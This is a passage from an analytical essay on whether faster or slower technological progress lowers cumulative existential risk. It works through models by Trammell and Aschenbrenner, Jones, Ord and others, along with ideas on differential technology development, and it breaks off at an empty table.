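The results for acceleration require every influence on the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which this does not happen. The hazard is A multiplied by x. As before, technology raises it and safety measures lower it, but x now follows a fixed timetable, falling as 1/(1 + t)². The fall in x might represent improvements in laws, institutions and tools that happen over time regardless of the rest of technology. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k.

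If k is 0.5, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the hazard falls only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5, so X becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. A one-off advance also does harm here. If technology becomes 22% more advanced at the start and stays that far ahead, X rises from 2 to 2.44 and the chance of survival drops to about 9%.

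The two models make different assumptions about what makes a civilisation safer. In the first, safety comes from technology and wealth, so faster progress brings it sooner. In the counterexample, safety depends on how much time has passed, so faster progress brings the dangers forward but not the protection. Both kinds of protection surely exist. Vaccines and cheap sensors come from technology, but treaties take years to negotiate and courts take years to decide who is liable for a new kind of harm. Doubling the speed of research would not double the speed of either.

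*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models frontier AI development, with researchers building up safety knowledge each month while capabilities grow. In this model, slower capability research gives them more time to build that knowledge before AI reaches each capability level, but it also exposes people to each level for longer. Whether slowing down raises or lowers the total risk depends on how productive the safety research is.

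### Policy that falls short

No single planner runs the world, and individuals may act sensibly while rival governments build weapons that nobody would want if they could all agree. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised this objection in a comment on Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, arguing that rivalry, rather than low consumption, drives dangerous spending. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because a planner acting for all of humanity would have had no reason to build nuclear arsenals, however poor people were, and making rival states richer does not obviously make them disarm.

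Greater wealth may not make competing companies more cautious. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the planner with firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below that size.

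There is also evidence that governments spend too little on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2024 paper in which Shulman and Thornley argue that the response to existential risk is far from optimal even at a conventional discount rate. This matters because the planner in the model is already allowed to be impatient. If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments fail by a standard that gives distant generations very little weight. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters.

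However, the result still holds if low spending is the only problem. Suppose governments always allow 10% more risky consumption than they should. If β is 2, the hazard is then 21% higher at every level of technology, and the chance of survival is lower. But faster progress still reduces the total risk, because the civilisation spends less time at each level.

Delays in policy weaken the case for faster growth more than underfunding safety does. The December 2024 model includes no delay, but its formulas allow a rough calculation. Doubling the growth rate from 2% to 4% a year halves the time spent at each level of technology, but it also leaves policy further behind. If laws and safety budgets always suit the technology of twenty years earlier, the doubling would still cut the risk from any given stretch of technology by about a fifth once the hazard is past its peak. With a lag of forty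 years, it would raise that risk by nearly a third.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slower progress would lower the cumulative risk only if a policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This fairly summarises the case of state risk, but it may reassure readers too much. A forty-year lag is long but not unheard of. Scientists warned about greenhouse gases in the 1970s, and governments still do not restrain them as most economists recommend. Even a short delay in regulation could leave the rules several generations behind a technology that changes completely within five years.

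### Does the danger ever end?

The case for speed also depends on there being a safe state that progress can reach, and David Thorstad doubts that there is one. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) is about how much good it does to reduce existential risk, but his answer bears directly on how much good it does to speed up progress.

He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times v, whatever the starting risk. Halving it from 20% to 10% does as much good as halving it from 2% to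 1%, because a higher risk this century comes with a higher risk in every later one.

Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would make reducing risk enormously valuable even if the present risk is high. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable increases the value of reducing risk only modestly while the risk stays high. Cutting the risk in every future century from 20% to 18% is worth only five ninths as much as the present century. Assuming that the danger is temporary does work, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, about an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

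On these figures, if the danger ends at a certain level of technology, and doubling the pace would get humanity there in five centuries instead of ten, humanity's chance of surviving until then rises from 11% to 33%. If the danger never ends, there is no safe period to reach sooner. Thorstad thinks the second case is more likely. In 2022 he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*, he argued more mildly that it was not well supported.

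Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply briefly, offering the Kuznets curve as the defence that the hypothesis had lacked. In a footnote they add that Thorstad had criticised the model in an earlier draft and that they believe the new one withstands the criticism. Their mechanism is economically plausible, since people do pay more for safety as they get richer. But showing that it works for a planner, with γ above 1 and β above α, does not show that the actual world has entered a dangerous period it will leave. Even in their simulation the exit is slow, with the hazard still about 2% a century some five centuries after the peak.

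If Thorstad is right that the danger stays high, the speed of progress can change only when the catastrophe happens, and slower progress may delay it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1. A society that stayed at a low level of technology with a constant hazard of 0.01% a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that rushed to a richer state with a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year could expect to last only 1,000.

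The division into finite and infinite X obscures an intermediate case, in which the risk might fall to a low level and stay there, say at 0.1% a century. Strictly speaking, X is then infinite and catastrophe is certain. But such a civilisation could expect to last about 100,000 years after reaching that level, and would have good reason to get through the dangerous period quickly. Anyone who would settle for a very long future can therefore accept much of the argument for speed without believing in perfect safety.

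### The safest rate of growth

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that concern for long-term survival should typically motivate faster development. In the abstract they published in December 2025, they state that some rate of technological growth minimises cumulative risk, and that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Speeding up raises consumption and lowers risk until growth reaches that rate, after which further acceleration raises both.

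The safest growth rate may be finite because faster development can itself be dangerous. According to a passage of the paper quoted by 2PM, the danger of new experiments may rise more than proportionally with their rate, in which case growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk. The safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. Slow policy can also make the safest rate finite. In the rough calculation with outdated rules, the safest long-run growth rate is about 4% a year with a twenty-year lag and about 2% with a forty-year lag, even with no transition risk.

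A positive optimum rules out zero growth as the safest policy, but it leaves open whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast. The result therefore does not support 2PM's conclusion that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The phrase "may easily be high" describes what happens under plausible assumptions. Somebody who thinks policy lags badly, or that haste causes accidents, can accept the whole model and still want to slow down.

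The result also concerns the pace of technology as a whole. In *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post from January 2025, James Pethokoukis drew on the 2024 version of the paper to suggest that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". But delaying AI alone would be a selective delay, which changes the path of technology that the basic model holds fixed. According to the paper, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

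The paper also doesn't argue against regulating the use of risky technology. Growth reduces risk in the policy model largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". By 2250 in the simulation, society gives up more than nine tenths of its potential consumption, though people still consume over four times as much as they did when the risk was highest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention that the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) might be read as saying that x should never fall far below 1, and they say that nothing in their paper supports that view.

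## When does slower progress lower the total risk?

Faster progress lowers the total risk when the danger comes from technology that already exists, because a civilisation spends less time exposed to each hazard. It doesn't lower the risk that comes from taking new steps, since a faster civilisation takes the same steps sooner and may take them less safely. The case for slowing down depends on how much haste adds to the danger of each step, and on what people do with the extra time.

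### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one does both good and harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom credits this more to luck than to care or wisdom.

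His best-known example is "easy nukes". Only governments have built nuclear bombs, because a bomb needs rare materials and large industrial plants, but nobody chose the physics that makes these necessary. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, a single angry person could have destroyed a city, and no police force could have watched everybody who owned the parts.

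Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have little ability to prevent crimes, the world has little ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His threshold for devastation is well below existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would count, as would a fall of more than half in world output that lasted over a decade.

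Drawing from the urn more slowly lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to inspect the next ball, change the order of the balls, or prepare the world for a black one. If they don't, and each ball has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being black, the chance of drawing 500 balls without a black one is about 61%, whether the draws take fifty years or five hundred. Slowing down would then delay a black ball without making one any less likely over the 500 draws.

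Inspection sometimes works, as when physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, though they also thought further work highly desirable. Preparation is harder, because for Bostrom it means much stronger preventive policing and global governance, and nobody could build either quickly. Strong global governance may also bring new dangers. The economist Robin Hanson worries that it would create a single point of failure and weaken the competition between political systems.

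### Russian roulette

The economist Charles Jones's 2016 work on growth and risk formalises the urn as a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, a given proportional increase in technology adds the same amount to the cumulative risk X, however long it takes.

Suppose that each doubling of technology adds 0.01 to X. Ten doublings then add 0.1, which gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. The ten doublings take about 350 years at a growth rate of 2% a year and about 700 years at 1%, but the risk is the same. A civilisation that never stops will eventually perish whatever its growth rate, but one that stops for good after three doublings faces a risk of only 3%.

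Stopping therefore lowers the total risk, but slowing does not. Slowing lowers the risk over the next 350 years to 4.9%, but only because the slower civilisation makes five doublings in that time and postpones the other five.

Jones's planner eventually stops if γ is above 1, because extra consumption then loses value so quickly that a rich society gains too little from another doubling to justify a 1% risk of losing everything. The advice to stop also assumes that stopping is safe, which is not quite true in a world with nuclear weapons.

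### How danger responds to speed

Jones assumes that the danger of a step doesn't depend on the pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper relaxes this assumption by adding the pace of progress, p, to their formula for the hazard rate:

hazard = d · A^α · p^ζ · x^β

The other symbols mean what they did before, with A for technology and x for the share of possible consumption that society keeps. The new exponent, ζ (zeta), measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. If ζ is 0, speed has no direct effect on the hazard rate and all the risk is state risk. If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the hazard rate. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples it.

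Slower progress lowers the yearly hazard, but the civilisation takes more years to reach a given level of technology. With no change in policy, the risk it accumulates between two levels of technology is proportional to p^(ζ−1). The table below shows the effect of halving the pace.

| ζ | Yearly hazard | Years taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 2 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 2 | × 1.41 |
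| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 0.35 | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 0.25 | × 2 | × 0.5 |

Slower progress thus raises the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and lowers it if ζ is above 1. Jones's model is the case where ζ is 1.

A value of ζ above 1 is plausible if new technologies are dangerous mainly in combination. Ten technologies introduced in the same year form 45 untried pairs. If five arrive one year and five the next, and people deal with the problems of the first five before the others appear, there are only 20 untried pairs. If danger comes from such pairs, it grows roughly with the square of the pace, so ζ is about 2. Overstretched staff and skipped tests would also raise ζ. A value below 1 is plausible if one precaution protects against many experiments at once, so that running them together adds little risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what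 follows from each range of ζ rather than estimating it, and the true value probably differs between technologies.

When ζ is between 0 and 1, slowing down raises the total risk, but stopping removes it. If ζ is 0.5, for example, cutting the pace to a hundredth multiplies the total risk by ten. A civilisation that slows down still reaches every dangerous level of technology eventually and spends much longer on the way, whereas one that stops never reaches the later levels. A slowdown is therefore a poor substitute for a halt, and evidence that a halt would be safe doesn't support the claim that slowing down would be safe.

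Policy can reverse the effect of speed. Once the planner in the model has begun to pay for safety, brief accelerations lower the total transition risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β / (γ − 1)

With the values from the simulation, where β is 2 and γ is 1.5, this threshold is 5 instead of 1. The planner reacts to a faster pace by restraining consumption more, and in the model the same restraint protects against everything under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens works like this because one system covers every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates how often safety measures can be shared.

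The required policy response is also extreme. If ζ is 2 and the pace doubles, the hazard would quadruple under unchanged policy. The planner limits the increase to about a third, and because the civilisation now spends half as long at each level, the total risk falls by about a third. But the planner must cut consumption by more than two fifths as soon as progress speeds up. It is hard to imagine a government doing this because research had accelerated. The threshold also stays at 1 until safety spending begins, which happens only around 2050 in the simulation, so even on the paper's own assumptions the lower threshold applies today.

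### An example with both kinds of risk

Most civilisations would face state risk and transition risk together. The numbers in this example are invented. A civilisation has to make as much progress as it would in a century at its present speed. State risk is 0.1% a year at any speed. Transition risk is 0.4% a year at the present speed and rises with the square of the speed, so ζ is 2.

| Speed | Years taken | X from state risk | X from transition risk | Total X | Chance of catastrophe |
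|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 50 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 57% |
| Present | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Half | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Quarter | 400 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 39% |

Half speed is the safest speed here. Slowing down further adds more state risk than it removes in transition risk, and at quarter speed the total risk is back to what it was before the civilisation slowed down. If the civilisation stopped altogether, it would avoid transition risk, but after 500 years its X would also reach 0.5, and it would have made no progress.

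A slight slowdown lowers the total risk if the transition hazard, multiplied by (ζ − 1), is larger than the state hazard. The transition hazard therefore only has to be larger than the state hazard when ζ is 2, but has to be more than ten times as large when ζ is 1.1.

The benefit of slowing down therefore shrinks quickly as ζ falls. If ζ were 1.5 in this example, the safest speed would be 63% of the present one, and slowing to it would reduce X only from 0.5 to 0.48. If ζ were 1, halving the speed would raise X to 0.6. The safest speed is also sensitive to the state hazard. At 0.01% a year, which is closer to the experts' estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war and pandemics, the safest speed with ζ at 2 would be about a sixth of the present one. Nobody has measured ζ or the state hazard, so two people who agree on the model could still recommend opposite policies.

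### Safety work that needs time

Haste may be dangerous partly because some safety work has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't build on a result that nobody has found yet, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't produce that result ten times sooner. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, which reliably acts on good values. He expected that many teams working in parallel, with plenty of computing power, could produce powerful AI, but that making it friendly would need a long chain of insights. Faster growth would then help the dangerous work more than the safety work. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, has argued that making AI safe may require progress on hard philosophical problems. If he is right, safety work is limited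 by the pace of philosophy, which neither money nor computing power has sped up much.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formalises this idea. The paper is about rivalry between two firms, but its account of risk applies more widely. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, whatever anyone does. There is no risk while capabilities stay at or below the level that this knowledge can handle. Above that level there is a hazard, which can grow as the gap widens.

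Speed can matter a lot in such a model. Suppose that capabilities can advance by up to one unit a year and safety knowledge by half a unit, and that each unit of gap adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard. After twenty years at full speed, a civilisation's capabilities are ten units ahead of its safety knowledge. If it then pauses, safety takes another twenty years to catch up. X is 0.2, half of it from the pause, and the chance of catastrophe is 18%. A civilisation that advances by half a unit a year reaches the same level of capability after the same forty years with no risk, because no gap opens.

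Fudenberg and Koh class this danger as state risk, because it depends on how far capabilities are ahead and continues even if nobody takes another step. So speed can be dangerous even if ζ is 0. A hurried step may be no riskier in itself but still leave the civilisation with technology it does not yet know how to handle.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that safety knowledge would keep growing at the same rate. A general slowdown, such as a long depression, would also slow safety research. If it halved the speed of both safety research and dangerous work in the illustration, the gap at each level of capability would stay the same but last twice as long, and X would double to 0.4. With dangerous work at half speed, X would rise unless safety research kept at least two thirds of its former speed. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires safety work to be slow and also to depend much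 less on growth than dangerous work does. That may be true of philosophy, which needs little equipment, but it is less likely for work that needs expensive laboratories or large computers.

Safety research may also need the dangerous technology. Doctors could not study how bacteria became resistant to a new antibiotic until the antibiotic existed. Gan reports an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. If every advance in capability speeds up safety work, waiting at a low level of capability helps less than the illustration implies. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the size of this effect is unknown too.

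### Slow institutions and late warnings

Slower progress also gives laws and regulators a chance to catch up. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Leimeister and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pacing problem" for innovation that outpaces the capacity to regulate it. If rules take ten years to write and a technology changes completely every five, halving the rate of change leaves the rules one version behind instead of two.

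This argument assumes that institutions work at a pace that doesn't depend on how quickly a technology spreads. That is true of some of their work, such as elections, court cases and the training of inspectors. But legislators often ignore a technology until many people use it or it causes an accident. If rules come only after a certain amount of use, slower adoption delays the rules too, and the civilisation lives with the unregulated technology for longer.

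Institutions also decay. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and it ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. Officials who remember a crisis retire, and budgets for preventing disasters shrink when no disaster comes. Suppose that safety depends on an agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year. It has about a 55% chance of lasting through a dangerous period of thirty years, but only a 30% chance if slower progress stretches the period to sixty. Slowing down therefore helps a civilisation whose institutions are still catching up, but it can harm one that already has good institutions and needs them to last until the danger has passed.

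The argument from warnings is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions about what happens in the meantime. Suppose that, at the present rate of progress, an accident reveals a danger eight years before the technology can cause a catastrophe, and that governments take ten years to act. They then act two years too late. If progress is half as fast, the technology takes sixteen years after the accident to become that dangerous, so governments act six years early. A slowdown may also delay the accident, but this doesn't matter because the accident still happens at the same point in the technology's development.

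Some harms become apparent only after a long delay. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so rapid adoption exposed many people before doctors could count the deaths. The argument applies to existential risk only if a smaller accident happens first and people recognise it as a warning. With some technologies, the first serious failure might be an existential catastrophe. The argument also assumes that governments act as quickly when progress is slow as they otherwise would. If halving the speed of progress makes the matter seem half as urgent, and governments therefore take twice as long to act, the slowdown achieves nothing.

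### Finding out whether to stop

Slowing down can lower the total risk even when it makes no individual step safer, because it gives people time to learn whether they should stop. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology would cause a catastrophe at full scale, and that ten years of observation at a smaller scale would reveal whether it would. A civilisation that scales up in five years runs the full 20% risk, while one that takes fifteen years finds out in time to stop. Slowing down can therefore help even in the Russian roulette model, where only stopping reduces the total risk.

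In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a government should regulate a technology under this kind of uncertainty. They distinguish learning by doing, which comes from building or using more of the technology, from learning by waiting, where information arrives over time while the technology's scale stays fixed. Learning by doing is risky because expansion is irreversible in their model, while waiting postpones the benefits.

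In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and a company decides how far to scale it up in each period. The company may know more than the government. It also cares less about harm to others than society does, or captures an unusually large share of the gains. The government could respond with taxes, a fixed ceiling or many other rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the government gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the government revises as it learns more. The company can choose any scale up to the cap.

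The worst case covers every way in which the company might learn and every degree of bias that the model allows. The cap protects society if the company is reckless. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, the government has no reason to object, because a company that is biased towards expansion and still holds back has presumably learned something that would make society want to hold back too. When technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is also the only policy that both has the best guarantee and gives the government no reason to replace it later. That matters because companies can try to influence a rule if they expect the government to abandon it.

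Being able to stop depends on starting slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, the best path of adoption is gradual and convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result also supports a cap that can rise. Neither paper recommends staying slow permanently, and the cap could rise quickly if the early evidence is favourable.

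Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider using the time to make the technology safer, through research or new institutions. In their model, a bad technology has some chance of becoming a good one in each period, and they assume that this chance never rises, and may fall, as the technology grows in scale. On that assumption, extra time is most valuable early on, while the technology is still small. Amodei's point about better models suggests the opposite, because it implies that safety researchers will get more done per month later on. When a slowdown should begin depends on which effect is larger, and that probably differs between technologies.

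A speed limit against existential catastrophe would face problems that the model leaves out. In the model, harm builds up while people use a bad technology, so a society that discovers the harm can limit it by going no further. A sudden extinction would leave no chance to respond. The government in the model can also enforce its cap perfectly, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set real limits and how to monitor them.

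Writing in June 2026, they call the 2023 open letter's proposal to pause giant AI experiments, partly in order to learn more first, premature. They reason that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that people had learned a great deal from scaling. This is reasonable evidence that learning by doing worked in those three years, but weaker evidence that the advice was wrong. An unwise risk can still turn out well, and in their own model, caution is valuable because of the cases in which the news turns out to be bad.

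### Does progress bring the end closer?

Slowing down can change how long humanity lives before a catastrophe, even if it leaves the probability of one unchanged. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress, including science, wealth, institutions and moral norms, came a year earlier. Economists usually count this as a lasting gain because life has generally been getting better, so in every later year people would live as well as they otherwise would have the year after.

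Ord points out that the value of advancing progress depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, then advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final, probably much higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and history is the same except that it lacks one year at today's quality. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

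The same argument works in reverse for a slowdown. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some future invention, delaying all progress by a year gives it one more year at roughly today's quality of life. This benefit is modest, and it is not a reduction in X, because the catastrophe is no less likely. Ord notes that if the final years would be ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance that the end has a fixed date is enough to justify speeding up. Speeding up by a year gains the value of nine present years if the date is fixed and loses one present year if it isn't, so the expected gain and loss are equal at a 10% chance.

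Ord's argument against speeding up applies to transition risk, which comes from particular inventions, because advancing progress brings every possible catastrophe of that kind forward. It does not apply to state risk, which comes from living at a dangerous level of technology. In that case, advancing progress by a year skips a year of danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models show, and may lengthen humanity's expected future. Ord recommends their exponent ζ as a promising way to cover both possibilities and the range between them.

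He says his argument does not challenge the view that progress is better than stasis. He also finds it plausible that societies are most stable when their economies grow steadily, at perhaps 3% to 5% a year. If so, a society growing at 2% should speed up, but one already growing at 5% might do harm by growing faster.

Ord's argument concerns progress as a whole, and he thinks the case for speed may be stronger for some kinds of progress than for others. But if speeding up everything would be bad and speeding up some parts would be good, then speeding up only the rest must be worse than speeding up everything. He suggests people may need to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delay progress in technology, science and the economy.

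## What happens when protective technology is held back while dangerous technology spreads?

The idea of favouring some kinds of progress over others, which Ord discusses, is older than his paper. It is the basis of differential technology development, which can put protective technologies first without changing a civilisation's average speed. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and a complete defence against it in year 30, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year in between, so that X is 0.01. If the civilisation develops everything at half speed, the gap lasts twenty years and X doubles to 0.02. Either bringing the defence forward by ten years or delaying the danger by ten years removes the risk altogether.

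A badly aimed restriction makes a civilisation less safe, because it delays protective technology more than dangerous technology. Regulators can easily make this mistake because one rule often covers both, and the people developing protective technology are more likely to obey it.

### Changing the order of technologies

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a ban would be especially hard to enforce if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and Bostrom wanted them to slow the dangerous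 ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the weapons, since it is very hard to stop weapons from spreading once many people have them.

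The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, from defensive technologies, which reduce the harm without modifying it, and substitutes, which provide the same benefit at less risk. The paper presents the approach as one way of finding policy options, which governments should then assess more broadly. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the argument under a new name.

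Anders Sandberg, one of the group, gives examples in a separate book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies include equipment that captures the carbon dioxide from a coal plant and the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, which stop a weapon from working without a code. Seat belts and airbags are defensive technologies, and solar panels are a substitute for fossil fuels. The armed forces resented the nuclear locks and were slow to install them, and according to one account they set some of the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them late.

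Solar power is the best evidence that a deliberate push can change the order in which technologies spread. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs roughly a tenth of what it did. Early buyers, many of them subsidised, made panels cheaper for everybody who came later. But fossil fuels had already spread across the world by then. A 2022 version of *Differential technology development* argues that the approach can still help at such a late stage, which is plausible for a harm that builds up over decades but much less so for one that could happen within hours.

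Sandberg also has a reason for preferring acceleration to delay. A protective project needs only one willing funder, whereas a restraint needs everyone to comply. If twenty laboratories independently consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. If twenty funders independently consider a good vaccine project, and each has an 80% chance of wrongly turning it down, there is still about a 99% chance that at least one pays for it. Real funders copy each other's judgements, which would lower the chance of funding but not remove the asymmetry.

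In late November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a similar idea to a much larger audience in his essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but thought AI different enough to need unusual care. He called his position "d/acc", short for "defensive acceleration", though he said the "d" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential".

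Buterin adds to Bostrom's idea a worry about who controls the defences. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him complaining that both sides of the AI debate have too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". An agency strong enough to decide which technologies the world may have could itself become a danger. Buterin therefore favours protection that many people can own and check for themselves, such as clean indoor air and secure software. But he doesn't reject delay. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) later discussed a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

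### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

All of these proposals need somebody to judge a technology before it has done much good or harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can still change a technology while it is young, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist change. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

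In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radio waves. As Sandberg tells it, officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. If Soviet military censors missed this use, a civilian research council will surely miss things too.

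The dilemma is real but weaker than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to large reductions in pollution and to the safety record of civil aviation. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Regulators can predict the effects of a new factory process's sulphur emissions without understanding the process, because the chemistry is the same. In aviation and nuclear power, nobody can foresee every failure, but engineers can build in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent organisations run the equipment. The article also notes that regulation usually lags before catching up, and that this counts as success only if the delay causes no irreversible harm.

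It also lists harder cases. Control tends to fail when the cause of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad capability with many uses. Advanced AI meets all three conditions, and much of biotechnology meets at least the last. Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from a technology's defining feature, as with research that makes a pathogen more transmissible, and when progress is smooth enough to extrapolate.

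Even with perfect foresight, a second difficulty would remain, which is that many technologies both protect and endanger people. Nielsen lists examples on which well-informed people disagree. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens millions of people, yet its purpose is to prevent nuclear war. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or might give companies and governments power over their minds. Some scientists hope to cool the planet by adding particles to the upper atmosphere, but this might disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen counts vaccines as clearly protective on balance, but a country could use even a vaccine offensively, by protecting its own people before releasing a disease.

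Bostrom and Nielsen disagree about which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom recommended pursuing surveillance vigorously because it would help enforce regulation, while Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, partly because it would speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that it might help attackers more. He also suspects that people's worries influence which technologies they classify as protective, since nanotechnology was a more prominent fear than superintelligence in 2002.

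Nielsen concludes that independent people should keep re-examining whether a given line of work is protective. I would add that we often get a better answer by asking about access to a technology instead of its invention. A tool that finds flaws in software is protective if the software's maker gets it first and dangerous if a criminal does. Somebody has to decide who gets such a tool and when, but they can do so without settling whether the tool itself is protective.

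### Two clocks

Withholding a new capability from defenders can leave them exposed to attack for longer. Suppose that attackers will have the capability in month 6, whatever anyone does, and that defenders need nine months after they get access to find their weak points, repair them and distribute the repairs to everyone who needs them. If defenders get access now, they will be ready in month 9, after three months of exposure. If a cautious developer makes them wait until month 6, they will be ready in month 15, after nine months of exposure.

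The developer may have a good reason to wait, because early access can lead to a leak. A tester may sell the capability, or a thief may steal it. Suppose a leak gives attackers the capability four months sooner, in month 2. The exposure then lasts seven months, compared with three if nothing leaks and nine without early access. It is still shorter than nine because defenders gain six months and attackers gain only four. Early access shortens the exposure as long as defenders gain more time from it than attackers gain from a leak.

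| Policy | Defenders ready | Attackers capable | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
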